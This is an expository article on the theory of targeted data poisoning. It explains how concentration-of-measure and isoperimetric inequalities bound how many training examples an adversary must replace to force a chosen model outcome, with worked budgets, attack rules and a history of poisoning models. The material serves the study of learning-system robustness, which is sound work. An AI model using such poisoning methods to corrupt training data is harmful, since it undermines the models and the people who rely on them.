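# Targeted data poisoning, concentration of measure and isoperimetric inequalities

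## The setting: a training set, a target set and a budget

In a data poisoning attack, an adversary alters part of a machine-learning system's training data so that the training algorithm, run as usual, produces a flawed model. In targeted data poisoning, the adversary wants one specific outcome, usually a wrong answer on one particular input, and does not care how the model behaves otherwise. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who has access to the bank's training data and wants the trained model to approve his own application.

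Geometry provides a good part of the answer to how much data such an adversary has to change. By the classical isoperimetric inequality, the disc has the shortest boundary of all plane regions of a given area. Adding a border of fixed width to any region of that area therefore enlarges it by at least as much as it would enlarge the disc. Similar inequalities hold for collections of training sets, where the distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ. If we take the training sets that lead to the outcome the adversary wants and add every training set within k replacements of one of them, the enlarged collection can hold almost all the probability, even when k is a small fraction of the number of examples and the original collection was improbable. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

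### Learning from labelled examples

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a description of an object, such as a patient's record, and y is its label, here 0 or 1. A training set S consists of n examples drawn independently from one distribution D. Despite the name, S is a sequence, since order and repetition count. A learner L is an algorithm that turns each training set into a classifier h = L(S), a function that assigns a label to every possible x. The risk of h is the probability that it errs on a fresh example, Pr[h(x) ≠ y] with (x, y) drawn from D.

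Even a good learner sometimes produces a bad classifier because its training set happens to be unrepresentative. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows for this with two parameters. A learner has error ε and confidence 1 − δ if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, the risk of L(S) is at most ε. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.001, at most about one in a thousand untampered training sets yields a classifier that is wrong on more than 2 per cent of patients. A class H of classifiers is PAC learnable if a single learner, given enough examples, can reach any ε and δ above zero on every distribution that some classifier in H labels without error.

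That last condition defines the realizable case. In the agnostic case, there may be no classifier in H that fits all the labels, perhaps because the labels are noisy. The relevant measure is then the excess error, which is the learner's error minus the smallest risk of any classifier in H.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible H is, and the usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. H shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in H produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that H shatters. The rules "positive if blood pressure exceeds t" have d = 1, because they can give a single reading either label but cannot mark the lower of two readings positive and the higher one negative. Straight lines that split a plane into a positive and a negative side have d = 3. Chornomaz,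 Koren and colleagues (2025) recall in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that, without an adversary, the best excess error in the agnostic case is of order √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is one percentage point, up to a constant factor.

### From an unwanted outcome to a target set

Suppose that the learner is deterministic. The training set then fixes the model, and with it every property of the model. "Errs on patient x" is true after training on some training sets and false after training on others, and the former make up the target set T. Its initial probability μ is the probability that an honest random training set already lies in T. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, write the same thing as a function that equals 1 on T and 0 elsewhere, so that μ is its average value. Nothing in the construction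 depends on the property being an error. "Has risk above ε" will do, and so will "rejects this applicant", a point that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, make in a remark on their own theorem. (A randomized learner breaks the link between training set and model, and the agnostic case will need such learners.)

The adversary receives S, replaces at most k of its n examples, and gives the result S′ to the learner. We call k the budget and η = k/n the corrupted fraction. The Hamming distance between S and S′ is the number of positions in which they differ, so it is at most k. The k-expansion of T, written Tₖ, contains every training set within Hamming distance k of some member of T.

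An adversary who sees the whole of S can reach the target exactly when S lies in Tₖ. The best possible attack therefore succeeds with probability Pr[Tₖ] and fails with probability γ = 1 − Pr[Tₖ]. The problem now involves only a set in a product space (a space of sequences with independent entries) and its expansion, not the inner workings of the learner. An isoperimetric inequality bounds Pr[Tₖ] from below using only μ, k and n, so any such bound immediately gives an attack on every deterministic learner.

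For example, suppose the training set is n = 1,001 yes/no records, each "yes" with probability 0.52, and the learner predicts whichever answer is more common. The adversary wants the prediction "no", so the target set consists of all sequences with at most 500 "yes" records. The number of "yes" records has mean 520.5 and standard deviation 15.8, which gives μ of about 0.10 by the normal approximation. Changing a "yes" to a "no" lowers the count by one, so the k-expansion consists of all sequences with at most 500 + k "yes" records.

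| Budget k | Corrupted fraction η | Largest "yes" count in the k-expansion | Probability of the k-expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 520 | 50% |
| 40 | 4% | 540 | 90% |
| 60 | 6% | 560 | 99.4% |

Sixty replacements make an event that had a one-in-ten chance nearly certain. The number needed depends on the standard deviation of the count, which grows like √n. With a million records, and the odds of "yes" adjusted to keep μ at 10 per cent, about 1,900 replacements, or 0.2 per cent of the data, would have the same effect.

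### What the adversary may do, and what it knows

The attacker in the table is offline: it sees all 1,001 records before changing any. An online attacker sees the examples one at a time and must decide whether to replace each before the next arrives. Against the majority learner, an online attacker can reach the same 99.4 per cent success rate by replacing the first 60 "yes" records it meets, but it nearly always makes all 60 replacements. The offline attacker makes about 21 on average, because it stops as soon as the "yes" count falls to 500. Some theorems bound the average number of replacements rather than the maximum, so their budgets are not directly comparable with maximum budgets.

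Timing within a single step also matters, because a replacing attacker sees the honest example before deciding whether to swap it, while an adaptive attacker must decide first. The adaptive attacker therefore uses almost half its budget on records that were already "no", and needs about 110 replacements where the replacing attacker needs 60.

Replacing examples keeps the size of the training set at n. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) also define attackers who only flip labels, only add examples or only remove them. They note that replacing examples is essentially as powerful as adding and removing them, except that it preserves the size of the set.

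The adversary may also be restricted to correct labels. Suppose a true labelling rule c exists, so that every honest example has the form (x, c(x)). In correctly labelled poisoning, also called plausible or clean-label poisoning, every replacement has that form too. An auditor who checks the labels one by one finds nothing wrong, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, call such attacks "defensible" because the adversary can always claim that the examples came from the honest source. The adversary can still choose which correctly labelled examples to insert. It can repeat one example many times, which shrinks the effective size of the training set, or pick true examples that happen to mislead this particular learner. The yes/no records have no rule c, since the same question receives both answers. The corresponding restriction there is that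 D could have produced each replacement, and a "no" record satisfies this restriction.

The attack theorems also assume a well-informed adversary. Its strategy may depend on the distribution, the labelling rule and the learner, and also on the test point if it wants an error on a particular one. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's polynomial-time attack needs only black-box access, meaning that the adversary can run the learner on training sets of its choice, ask for the true label of any x, and draw fresh examples from D. Even this is a strong assumption, since the loan applicant probably can't retrain the bank's model at will. Generous assumptions about the adversary make a theorem about attacks weaker and a theorem about defences stronger. Restricting the adversary to correct labels has the opposite effect.

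### Three goals

In instance-targeted poisoning, an adversary wants to raise the error on one chosen test point x. The target set contains the training sets that produce a model that errs on x, and μ is the probability of that error under honest training. This probability is over training sets, with x held fixed, so μ = 0.01 means that one honest training run in a hundred produces a model that errs on x.

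The attacker may instead want to lower the learner's confidence. The target set then contains the training sets whose model has risk above ε, and μ is 1 minus the original confidence. Even an attack that drives the confidence to almost zero may do little damage, because it only has to push the risk above ε. If ε is 2 per cent, a model with a risk of 2.1 per cent counts as a success for the attacker.

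Raising the average risk is harder, because a single poisoned training set has to cause errors across the whole population of test points. Suppose 100 hospitals each have 1,001 yes/no records, and a learner takes a separate majority for each hospital. An adversary targeting one hospital needs to replace 60 records, or 0.06 per cent of all the data, for 99.4 per cent success there. Doing the same to every hospital takes 6,000 replacements, or 6 per cent. The classifiers that assign each hospital its own answer have VC dimension d = 100, and d matters because an adversary who corrupts a fraction η of all the data can corrupt a fraction dη of the part that determines the prediction at one test point. Chornomaz and colleagues use a version of this set-up, with d coins of unknown bias, to find the limits of learning with noisy labels.

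Hanneke and colleagues define the adversarial risk as the probability, over a training set S and a test example (x, y) drawn without tampering, that some S′ within Hamming distance k of S makes the learner err on x. Like the average risk, it averages over test points, but the adversary may choose a different S′ for each one. It therefore measures the share of the population that an instance-targeted attacker could harm.

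### Two kinds of bound

Some results in this field, called universal attacks, hold for every deterministic learner and every distribution. If the target set has initial probability μ, then some adversary with budget k reaches it with probability at least 1 − γ. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a theorem of this form in 2018, in which the replacements are correctly labelled. By their formula, about 3,400 replacements in a million examples are enough to raise an initial probability of 1 in 1,000 to 99 per cent.

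The formula takes μ as given, but how many test points are vulnerable depends on how the learner's errors are spread. Two learners can both have an average risk of 1 per cent. If one errs on each test point in 1 per cent of honest training runs, the attack works on the entire population. If the other always errs on the same 1 per cent of points and never on the rest, then under correctly labelled poisoning the target set for the rest has probability zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the adversary any success on them. Hanneke and colleagues object that the earlier attack papers show how to amplify the error on a given point, say from 0.01 to 0.5, but don't establish what fraction of points is vulnerable.

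Bounds of the other kind guarantee that some learner keeps its adversarial risk below a certain level on every distribution and against every adversary with corrupted fraction η. In the realizable case, Gao and colleagues proved that PAC learnable classes stay learnable under instance-targeted poisoning as long as k/n tends to zero, and that a budget proportional to n can prevent learning. Hanneke and colleagues then showed that the best achievable adversarial risk is of order dη. Their proof that no learner does better also gives an attack on every learner. This attack needs no initial error but relies on a distribution chosen to be hard, whereas the universal attack works on any distribution provided μ is not too small.

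With n = 1,000,000 and k = 3,400, the universal attack defeats any deterministic learner on any test point where μ is at least 1 in 1,000. But η is only 0.34 per cent, so for a class of small VC dimension, some deterministic learner keeps all but a few per cent of test points safe, if the constant in the bound is modest. Both bounds can hold only if that learner, when trained on unpoisoned data, errs with probability below 1 in 1,000 on nearly every test point.

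## Isoperimetric inequalities in product spaces, 1951 to 1995

A collection of training sets has no boundary length, so the classical inequality carries over only in the form that compares regions after adding a border. The t-neighbourhood of a body is the set of all points within distance t of it. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, states that in any number of dimensions, the ball has the smallest t-neighbourhood among all bodies of a given volume. He is interested in large t, and warns that intuition from three dimensions is no guide to high dimensions.

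### Lévy's sphere

In a 1951 book, the French mathematician Paul Lévy stated an isoperimetric inequality for the surface of a sphere and sketched a proof. Schechtman (1999) explains in *Concentration, results and applications* that round caps have the smallest neighbourhoods among all sets of the same area on the sphere. A hemisphere is a cap, so if a set covers half the sphere, its neighbourhood is at least as large as a hemisphere's neighbourhood of the same width.

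How fast a hemisphere grows as its edge is pushed outwards depends on the dimension. On an ordinary globe, pushing the edge out by 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) raises the hemisphere's share of the surface from 50 to 51.5 per cent. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the share left uncovered after pushing the edge out by t is at most √(π/8) · e^(−(n−2)t²/2). For n = 10,000 and t = 0.03, this bound is 0.7 per cent, so nearly the whole sphere lies within 1.7 degrees of any set that covers half of it.

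A similar inequality holds for points whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. If a set has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then its t-neighbourhood has probability at least Φ(a + t) in any number of dimensions, with equality for half-spaces.

In the 1970s Vitali Milman used Lévy's inequality to give a simpler proof of Dvoretzky's theorem that high-dimensional convex bodies have nearly round cross-sections. He then pressed other mathematicians to look for the same effect elsewhere. The standard way to quantify it is the concentration function α(k), the largest probability that can remain outside the k-expansion of a set whose own probability is at least ½. Measure is concentrated when α(k) is tiny for values of k that are small compared with the diameter of the space.

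Concentration can be described equivalently in terms of functions. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. If α is small, then every 1-Lipschitz function is close to its median except on a set of small measure, as Lévy had already noticed on the sphere. Conversely, if every 1-Lipschitz function is nearly constant in this sense, then α is small, because the distance to a given set is a 1-Lipschitz function. The proof for training sets below uses this converse.

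### Harper's theorem

The simplest training sets are sequences of n fair bits. The Hamming ball of radius r around a sequence contains all sequences that differ from it in at most r positions. In 1966 Lawrence Harper showed that a Hamming ball has the smallest k-expansion, for every k, among all subsets of {0,1}ⁿ with the same number of members.

Suppose five voters each vote 0 or 1. The majority rule, the rule that copies the first voter, and the parity rule, which outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd, each output 1 on 16 of the 32 possible sequences. An adversary who wants a 1 and may change one vote can always get it under the copying rule, by changing the first vote if necessary, and under the parity rule, by changing any vote if necessary. Under the majority rule, the adversary succeeds only on the 26 sequences that have at least two ones. The 16 sequences with at least three ones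 form a Hamming ball of radius 2 around 11111, so by Harper's theorem the adversary succeeds on at least 26 sequences under any rule that outputs 1 on 16.

For sizes that fall between two balls, the slowest-growing set is a ball together with part of the next layer, filled in a particular order. The 1-expansion of such a set is a set of the same type, so applying the one-step result k times gives the result for k steps. Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, proved that sets with nearly the smallest possible boundary are close to Hamming balls, in a slightly generalised sense. A rule on fair bits whose robustness is close enough to the best possible therefore has to work roughly like a vote count, perhaps after reversing some of the votes.

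In terms of probability, compare a target set T with the threshold set of all sequences that contain at least t ones. If T is at least as probable as the threshold set, then Tₖ is at least as probable as the set of sequences with at least t − k ones. Etesami, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions*, give the theorem in this form and re-prove it with an online attack. The number of ones has standard deviation √n/2, so k changes are worth 2k/√n standard deviations, and the normal approximation turns the bound into

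Pr[Tₖ] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + 2k/√n), approximately.

This is the Gaussian inequality again, with 2k/√n in place of t.

### Growth without an exact inequality

Unlike a fair bit, a real training example such as a patient's record can take a vast number of values, with unequal probabilities. Nobody has a general description of the slowest-growing sets for sequences of such entries. Schechtman notes that exact solutions exist in relatively few interesting spaces. The exact answer is unknown for permutations, for example, and balls are not always optimal there. But a lower bound on the expansion is useful even if no set attains it, and such bounds are much easier to prove. Mahloujifar and colleagues make the same point in their work on attacks, and list martingale methods, differential geometry and bounds on eigenvalues among the ways of proving concentration directly.

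The earliest general bounds for product spaces date from the 1970s and are known as the blowing-up lemma. Grigory Margulis proved a version for bits in 1974, Rudolf Ahlswede, Péter Gács and János Körner proved a more general one in 1976, and Katalin Marton published a short proof in 1986. If the probability of a sequence of sets shrinks more slowly than e^(−cn) for every c > 0, or doesn't shrink at all, then there are budgets k, with k/n tending to zero, for which the probability of the k-expansion tends to 1. An adversary therefore needs only a vanishing fraction of the examples. As stated, the lemma doesn't specify how fast that fraction vanishes, so the budget could grow like √n or like n/log n.

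According to Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), *Computational Concentration of Measure*, the square-root rate is implicit in work by Dan Amir and Milman from 1980 and in a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman, and explicit in Colin McDiarmid's 1989 survey and in Talagrand's paper, published in 1995. Talagrand says that the 1986 book treats only special cases, but that its proof extends word for word to all product spaces. The bound there has the form α(k) ≤ K · e^(−k²/(Kn)), with a constant K that nobody had tried to make small.

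Schechtman considers the values of such constants of little importance for the applications he has in mind, but in a poisoning attack the constant determines how many examples the adversary has to replace. A martingale theorem in his survey shows that if a set of bit sequences of length n has probability one half, the probability outside its k-expansion is at most 2e^(−k²/(8n)). For n = 10,000, this bound guarantees that about 650 changes cover 99 per cent of the sequences, whereas Harper's theorem shows that 116 are enough.

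The concentration function α applies only to sets of probability at least ½, and an adversary's target set T may have a much smaller probability μ. Mahloujifar and colleagues handle such sets with a short argument that works in any space. Suppose that μ > α(b) but the b-expansion of T has probability at most ½. The complement of that expansion then has probability at least ½, so its own b-expansion has probability at least 1 − α(b), which is greater than 1 − μ, and must therefore contain a point of T. That point is within distance b of a point outside the b-expansion of T, which is a contradiction. Therefore, b replacements expand T to a set of probability greater than ½, and further replacements, as many as α requires, bring the probability close to 1.

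### McDiarmid's inequality

For training sets there is a more economical route, through the inequality McDiarmid published in 1989. Let f be a function of n independent entries that changes by at most 1 when a single entry changes, and let m be its mean. Then for every λ ≥ 0,

Pr[f ≥ m + λ] ≤ e^(−2λ²/n) and Pr[f ≤ m − λ] ≤ e^(−2λ²/n).

Zhao states a more general version in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, where the effect of each entry has its own limit cᵢ and the sum of the cᵢ² replaces n. The entries can be of any kind and can have different distributions.

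The proof reveals the entries one by one and tracks the average of f over all possible values of the entries not yet revealed. This average starts at m and equals f after the last entry. Let Dᵢ be its change when entry i is revealed. Given the earlier entries, Dᵢ has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1, because changing entry i alone changes f by at most 1. A lemma of Wassily Hoeffding bounds the average of e^(sDᵢ) for any such variable by e^(s²/8). Applying the lemma n times, starting from the last entry, shows that the average of e^(s(f−m)) is at most e^(ns²/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability that f ≥ m + λ is then at most e^(−sλ + ns²/8), and choosing s = 4λ/n gives e^(−2λ²/n). The same argument applied to −f gives the same bound on the probability that f ≤ m − λ.

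The proof uses independence when it combines two values of entry i with the same later entries. Without independence, the conclusion can fail completely. For example, if a training set consists of n copies of one fair coin toss, the set {all ones} has probability ½, and so does its k-expansion for every k below n.

### A two-step proof for training sets

Let T be a target set with initial probability μ > 0, and let f(S) be the Hamming distance from the training set S to the nearest member of T. Changing one example in S changes f by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to f for any T. The remaining step is to bound the mean m of f from above.

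The distance is zero exactly when S lies in T, which happens with probability μ. But zero is also a downward deviation of size m from the mean. The lower tail with λ = m therefore gives

μ = Pr[f ≤ m − m] ≤ e^(−2m²/n), and hence m ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

If the average distance were any larger, honest training sets would fall into T less often than they do.

The upper tail now limits how many training sets lie much farther away than average. With λ = √(n ln(1/γ)/2), the probability that f ≥ m + λ is at most γ. Adding the two distances, an adversary who sees the whole training set reaches T with probability at least 1 − γ if its budget is

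k = √(n/2) · (√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/γ)).

For n = 10,000 and μ = 0.01, the average distance from a training set to the target set T is at most about 152 replacements. With γ = 0.01 the second term adds another 152, so a random training set lies within distance 304 of T with probability at least 99 per cent. Changing about 3 per cent of the examples can therefore raise the probability of an outcome from 1 per cent to at least 99 per cent. The budget grows like √n, as it did for the majority learner, so 0.3 per cent is enough with a million examples.

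Here μ and γ play symmetrical roles, and each enters only through the square root of a logarithm. Reducing μ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the adversary's budget from 304 to 415. Making an error rarer therefore gives a learner little protection, unless the error's initial probability is exponentially small in n or zero.

### Talagrand's inequality

Talagrand's version of the result is the one that later work on poisoning quotes most often. A random point lies at distance k or more from a set of probability μ with probability at most

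e^(−k²/n) / μ.

Setting Talagrand's bound equal to γ gives the budget k = √(n ln(1/(μγ))). The bound follows from the two-step bound because, with x = k/√n and A = √ln(1/μ), the two-step exponent 2(x − A/√2)² exceeds Talagrand's x² − A² by (x − √2·A)², which is never negative. If k is smaller than the bound on the mean distance, the two-step argument does not apply, but Talagrand's expression is then at least 1, so it holds trivially. The two budgets coincide when μ = γ. When μ and γ are very different, the two-step budget is lower, though never by more than a factor of √2.

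Talagrand had a different proof, by induction on the number of entries, and its steps explain why fair bits keep turning up as the worst case. He bounds the average of e^(sf) by e^(ns²/4)/μ. Suppose that this holds for sequences of length n − 1, and take a sequence of length n that ends in ω. One way to reach T is to keep ω and change earlier entries until they form the beginning of some member of T that also ends in ω. The other way is to give up ω, at a cost of one change, after which the earlier entries only have to form the beginning of any member of T at all. Taking the cheaper route for each ω and averaging leaves an inequality about functions of one entry: for every function g with values between 0 and 1,

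average of min(eˢ, 1/g) × average of g ≤ ½ + (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/4.

The left side is largest when g takes only the values 1 and e⁻ˢ, each with probability one half, so in the worst case the last entry behaves like a fair coin. The right side is at most e^(s²/4), which completes the induction. Markov's inequality with s = 2k/n then gives Talagrand's bound.

The same proof covers examples that cost different amounts to replace. If replacing example i costs aᵢ and the adversary spends u in total, the exponent becomes −u²/Σaᵢ². Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 examples cost one unit each and the other 100 cost ten each. The sum of squares is then 19,900, and for μ = γ = 0.01 the adversary needs at most 429 units, compared with at most 304 if every example cost one unit.

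Talagrand included the plain Hamming-distance bound mainly as an easy introduction to his method, since it could already be proved with martingales. One of his stronger theorems, for sets of probability at least ½, allows the weight of each coordinate to depend on the point whose distance from the set is measured. He doubted that martingales could be used to prove it.

### Threshold sets and the limits of the bound

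Some sets require the square-root budget. For example, let T be the set of sequences of n fair bits with at least n/2 + s ones. When s is large compared with √n but small compared with n, the probability μ of T is e^(−2s²/n), up to a factor that barely affects its logarithm. Solving for s gives √(n ln(1/μ)/2), which is the upper bound on the mean distance. A typical sequence has about n/2 ones and lies about s changes away from T, because each change adds at most one to the count. A sequence with unusually few ones lies farther away, and the same calculation for the lower tail of the count gives the second term of the budget.

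For larger probabilities, the neglected factors leave a gap between the upper bounds and the number of changes that threshold sets require. The table compares this number, calculated by the normal approximation, with the two upper bounds, rounded up, for n = 10,000.

| Initial probability μ | Failure probability γ | Threshold set of fair bits | Two-step bound | Talagrand's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
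| 0.5 | 0.01 | 116 | 211 | 231 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 233 | 304 | 304 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 354 | 415 | 430 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 475 | 526 | 526 |

The two-step bound is 81 per cent too high in the first row and 11 per cent too high in the last. No bound that holds for all product spaces can be lower than the values in the threshold column, because fair bits are one such space.

### How little a few votes change

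The two-step bound is useless against an adversary who can change only a handful of examples. For n = 10,000 and μ = ½, the bound on the mean distance is 59, so the proof gives no information about a budget of 10. Such an adversary may be able to achieve little, as majority voting on fair bits shows.

In 1985 Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial asked how n parties can jointly toss a coin if an adversary may corrupt some of them. In one solution, each party tosses its own coin and all accept the majority result. An adversary that wants a 1 gains from changing k votes only if the number of ones is between 1 and k short of a majority. For odd n, each of these k values has probability at most √(2/(πn)), or about 0.8/√n, so the adversary raises the probability of a 1 by at most about 0.8k/√n, even if it sees every vote before it acts.

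With n = 10,001 votes, a majority needs 5,001 ones. An adversary who can change k = 10 votes succeeds whenever there are already at least 4,991 ones, so it also wins at the ten counts from 4,991 to 5,000. Each of these counts has a probability of just under 0.008, so the chance that the majority is 1 rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. To raise it to 99 per cent, the adversary would have to change about 116 votes.

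Majority thus withstands an adversary whose budget is well below √n but fails against one whose budget is a few multiples of √n. By Harper's theorem, no other rule that outputs 1 with probability ½ on an odd number of fair bits gives less power to an adversary who sees all the bits. Ben-Or and Linial asked about a broader setting, in which the parties may send messages other than single bits and the adversary chooses whom to corrupt while the messages are still arriving. They conjectured that majority is optimal there too, according to Kalai, Komargodski and Raz in *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols*.

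### Which constants are sharp

For fair bits, Harper's theorem gives the exact minimum number of sequences in the expanded set. Entries in a real training set contain more information, but the leading constant of the two-step bound is still the best possible if the possible examples can be split into two groups of equal probability, such as patients with blood pressure above and below the median. Replacing a patient's record changes the number of readings above the median by at most one, however much information the record contains. The set of training sets with at least t such readings therefore expands exactly as slowly as the corresponding threshold set of fair bits, so allowing more possible values per entry does not force every target set to expand faster.

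Talagrand left open a slightly weaker form of the question of whether a richer alphabet could let a target set expand more slowly than thresholds of fair bits. He asked whether there is a fixed K such that, for every set of probability at least ½, the probability of lying k or more away from the set is at most K · e^(−2k²/n). Fair bits satisfy this, by Harper's theorem. In general, the two-step bound is larger than this by a factor that grows like e^(2.35k/√n). Talagrand noted that it would be enough to settle the question for sequences of bits, possibly with different odds in each position, and he expected fair bits to be the worst case.

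If every entry is a bit that equals 1 with the same probability p, sets grow faster the further p is from ½. Talagrand proved a version of the bound with 2p(1 − p) in place of the ½ under the square roots, and with an error term that is negligible when p is fixed and k is small compared with n^(2/3). The budget is then multiplied by 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.6 for p = 0.1 and 0.2 for p = 0.01. It shrinks because the number of ones varies less than it does for fair bits, so the unlikely values an adversary wants to reach are fewer changes away.

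## From proportional damage to a square-root budget, 1985 to 2018

Talagrand's bound was in print by 1995, but the poisoning attack that follows from it appeared only in 2018. Learning theorists had been studying corrupted training data since 1985, but they asked how far an adversary can raise a learner's risk, which is an average over test points. They found that the damage is proportional to the corrupted fraction, so an adversary who controls 0.3 per cent of a million examples does little damage by that measure. The 2018 theorem shows that the same adversary can make a single chosen outcome nearly certain, provided that training on clean data occasionally produces it.

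### Malicious and nasty noise

In 1985 Valiant added an adversary to his model of learning. Each time the learner requests an example, the adversary independently gains control with probability η and can then supply any point with any label. The adversary knows the true labelling rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. In this model, called malicious noise, the number of corrupted examples among n examples varies around ηn and has no fixed cap.

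Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for all but trivial classes no learner can guarantee a risk below η/(1 − η), however many examples it receives. Their proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. In a simplified version, D produces only two kinds of patient, a rare kind with probability ε and a common kind, and H contains two classifiers that disagree only about the rare kind. If the rare patient's true label is 1, the adversary uses every turn to insert a rare patient with label 0, so rare patients appear with label 1 at frequency (1 − η)ε and with label 0 at frequency η. If the true label is 0, the adversary inserts rare patients with label 1 instead. When η = (1 − η)ε, the two labels are equally frequent in both cases, so the data contain no information about which is true. For one of the two true labels, any learner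 therefore misclassifies the rare patient with probability at least one half, and its risk is then at least ε = η/(1 − η). Guaranteeing a risk below 10 per cent thus requires η to be below 9.1 per cent.

With enough data, a learner can get close to this limit by choosing the classifier in H that disagrees with the fewest training examples. If the true rule belongs to H, it disagrees only with examples the adversary supplied, so the chosen classifier disagrees with at most about ηn examples. Even if all of these are among the (1 − η)n honest examples, the classifier errs on a fraction η/(1 − η) of the honest examples, and its risk is about the same if H has finite VC dimension. Kearns and Li prove a version with a looser constant, in which the risk stays below ε whenever η is below ε/4.

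The VC dimension d affects how much data the learner needs, but not the largest corruption rate it can tolerate. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when η is Δ below that rate. Kearns and Li found one setting in which a larger d lowers the tolerable rate. A learner that sees only positive examples and must succeed with high confidence can tolerate a corrupted fraction at most on the order of ε/d.

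In 2002 Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, a model in which the adversary sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to corrupt. Learning under nasty noise is at least as hard as learning under malicious noise of the same rate. How the two compare for efficient algorithms was still being studied in 2025, in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*

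The limit on the risk is now 2η. Suppose the rare patient has probability 2η. The adversary uses its whole budget to relabel half of that patient's examples, so the patient's two labels are again equally frequent. Conversely, the classifier that best fits the corrupted data disagrees with at most ηn examples in it. Restoring the original examples adds at most another ηn disagreements, so the classifier's risk is at most about 2η when data are plentiful.

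These limits concern average risk, and the proofs that no learner can do better rely on wrong labels and specially constructed distributions. On such a distribution, a nasty adversary with η = 0.3 per cent can force a risk of 0.6 per cent. Neither limit gives the probability that an adversary will succeed against a particular patient under the hospital's actual distribution.

### Control over random examples

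In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied that patient's problem for an arbitrary distribution, learner and test point, asking how much an adversary can raise the error at that point using only correctly labeled examples. In their model, p-tampering, the adversary controls each example independently with probability p. It can replace the examples it controls with any that D could have produced, and it knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. Since it controls about pn examples, p corresponds to η.

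Let g be the probability of the outcome the adversary wants, given the examples so far and assuming that the rest come honestly from D. It starts at μ and ends at 1 or 0. In their later paper on p-tampering, Mahloujifar and colleagues devised a way of pushing g upwards whose effect they could calculate exactly. When the adversary has control, it draws a candidate from D and works out g′, the value that g would take if it kept the candidate. Rescaled to probabilities, their rule is to reject the candidate with probability

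(1 − g′) / (2 − p − (1 − p)g)

and draw again, until a candidate survives. Once we allow for the chance 1 − p that the adversary has no control, the rule multiplies the probability of each possible next example by

(1 − p + pg′) / (1 − p + pg).

Over a whole training set these factors form a product in which each numerator cancels the next denominator. What remains is 1/(1 − p + pμ) for every training set in the target set and (1 − p)/(1 − p + pμ) for every other one. The attack therefore raises the probability of the target set from μ to exactly

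μ / (1 − p + pμ).

An adversary who controls a tenth of the data in this way raises a probability of 50 per cent to 52.6 per cent, and one of 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The adversary can estimate g by simulation, so the attack runs in polynomial time with an arbitrarily small reduction in its gain. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already reached the same gain for yes/no outcomes in 2017. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as a loss between 0 and 1, their efficient attack guaranteed only about two thirds of the later rule's gain when p is small.

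The gain is small because the guarantee has to cover every learner, including one that copies the label of the first training example and ignores the rest. Against that learner, the adversary benefits only if it controls the first example, so it gains at most p(1 − μ). A majority vote over many records is much easier to sway, since the adversary can use every record it controls. But a guarantee that covers every learner can't exceed order p under p-tampering, however the adversary picks substitutes.

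Mahloujifar and colleagues also considered an even weaker attacker, who can only discard an honest example and accept whatever D produces next. Iddo Bentov, Ariel Gabizon and David Zuckerman had studied this form of tampering in Bitcoin, where a miner with a share p of the computing power may find the next block and discard it. The attacker raises μ to μ(1 + p)/(1 + pμ), which for p = 0.1 takes 1 per cent to just under 1.1 per cent. Discarding is also harder to notice than p-tampering when the honest data contain mistakes. If D mislabels 1 per cent of its examples, discarding with p = 0.1 raises the share of wrong labels to at most 1.1 per cent, while p-tampering can raise it to 11 per cent.

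Average risk, by contrast, hardly increases under p-tampering in the realizable case. All the labels are correct, and about (1 − p)n of the examples are untouched random draws. A classifier that fits the whole training set also fits these, so its risk is what one would expect from training on (1 − p)n untampered examples. Tampering with a tenth of the data therefore does little more harm than removing that tenth, whereas malicious noise at the same rate can force a risk of 11 per cent.

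This protection disappears if the attacker can see each honest example before deciding whether to replace it. The attacker can then replace every example of a rare kind of patient with a correctly labelled common one, leaving the learner no data on how to label the rare kind. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that PAC learning can become impossible against such a replacing attacker. It remains possible against an adaptive attacker, who has to decide before seeing the honest example and so can't pick out the rare patients.

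### Corrupted data providers

Training data often come from several sources, such as hospitals that train a joint model. An adversary who corrupts one hospital controls all of its records, so control over one example is no longer independent of control over another. In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed found an attack that works without this independence. Their *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2019) stated how powerful the attack is for an arbitrary outcome.

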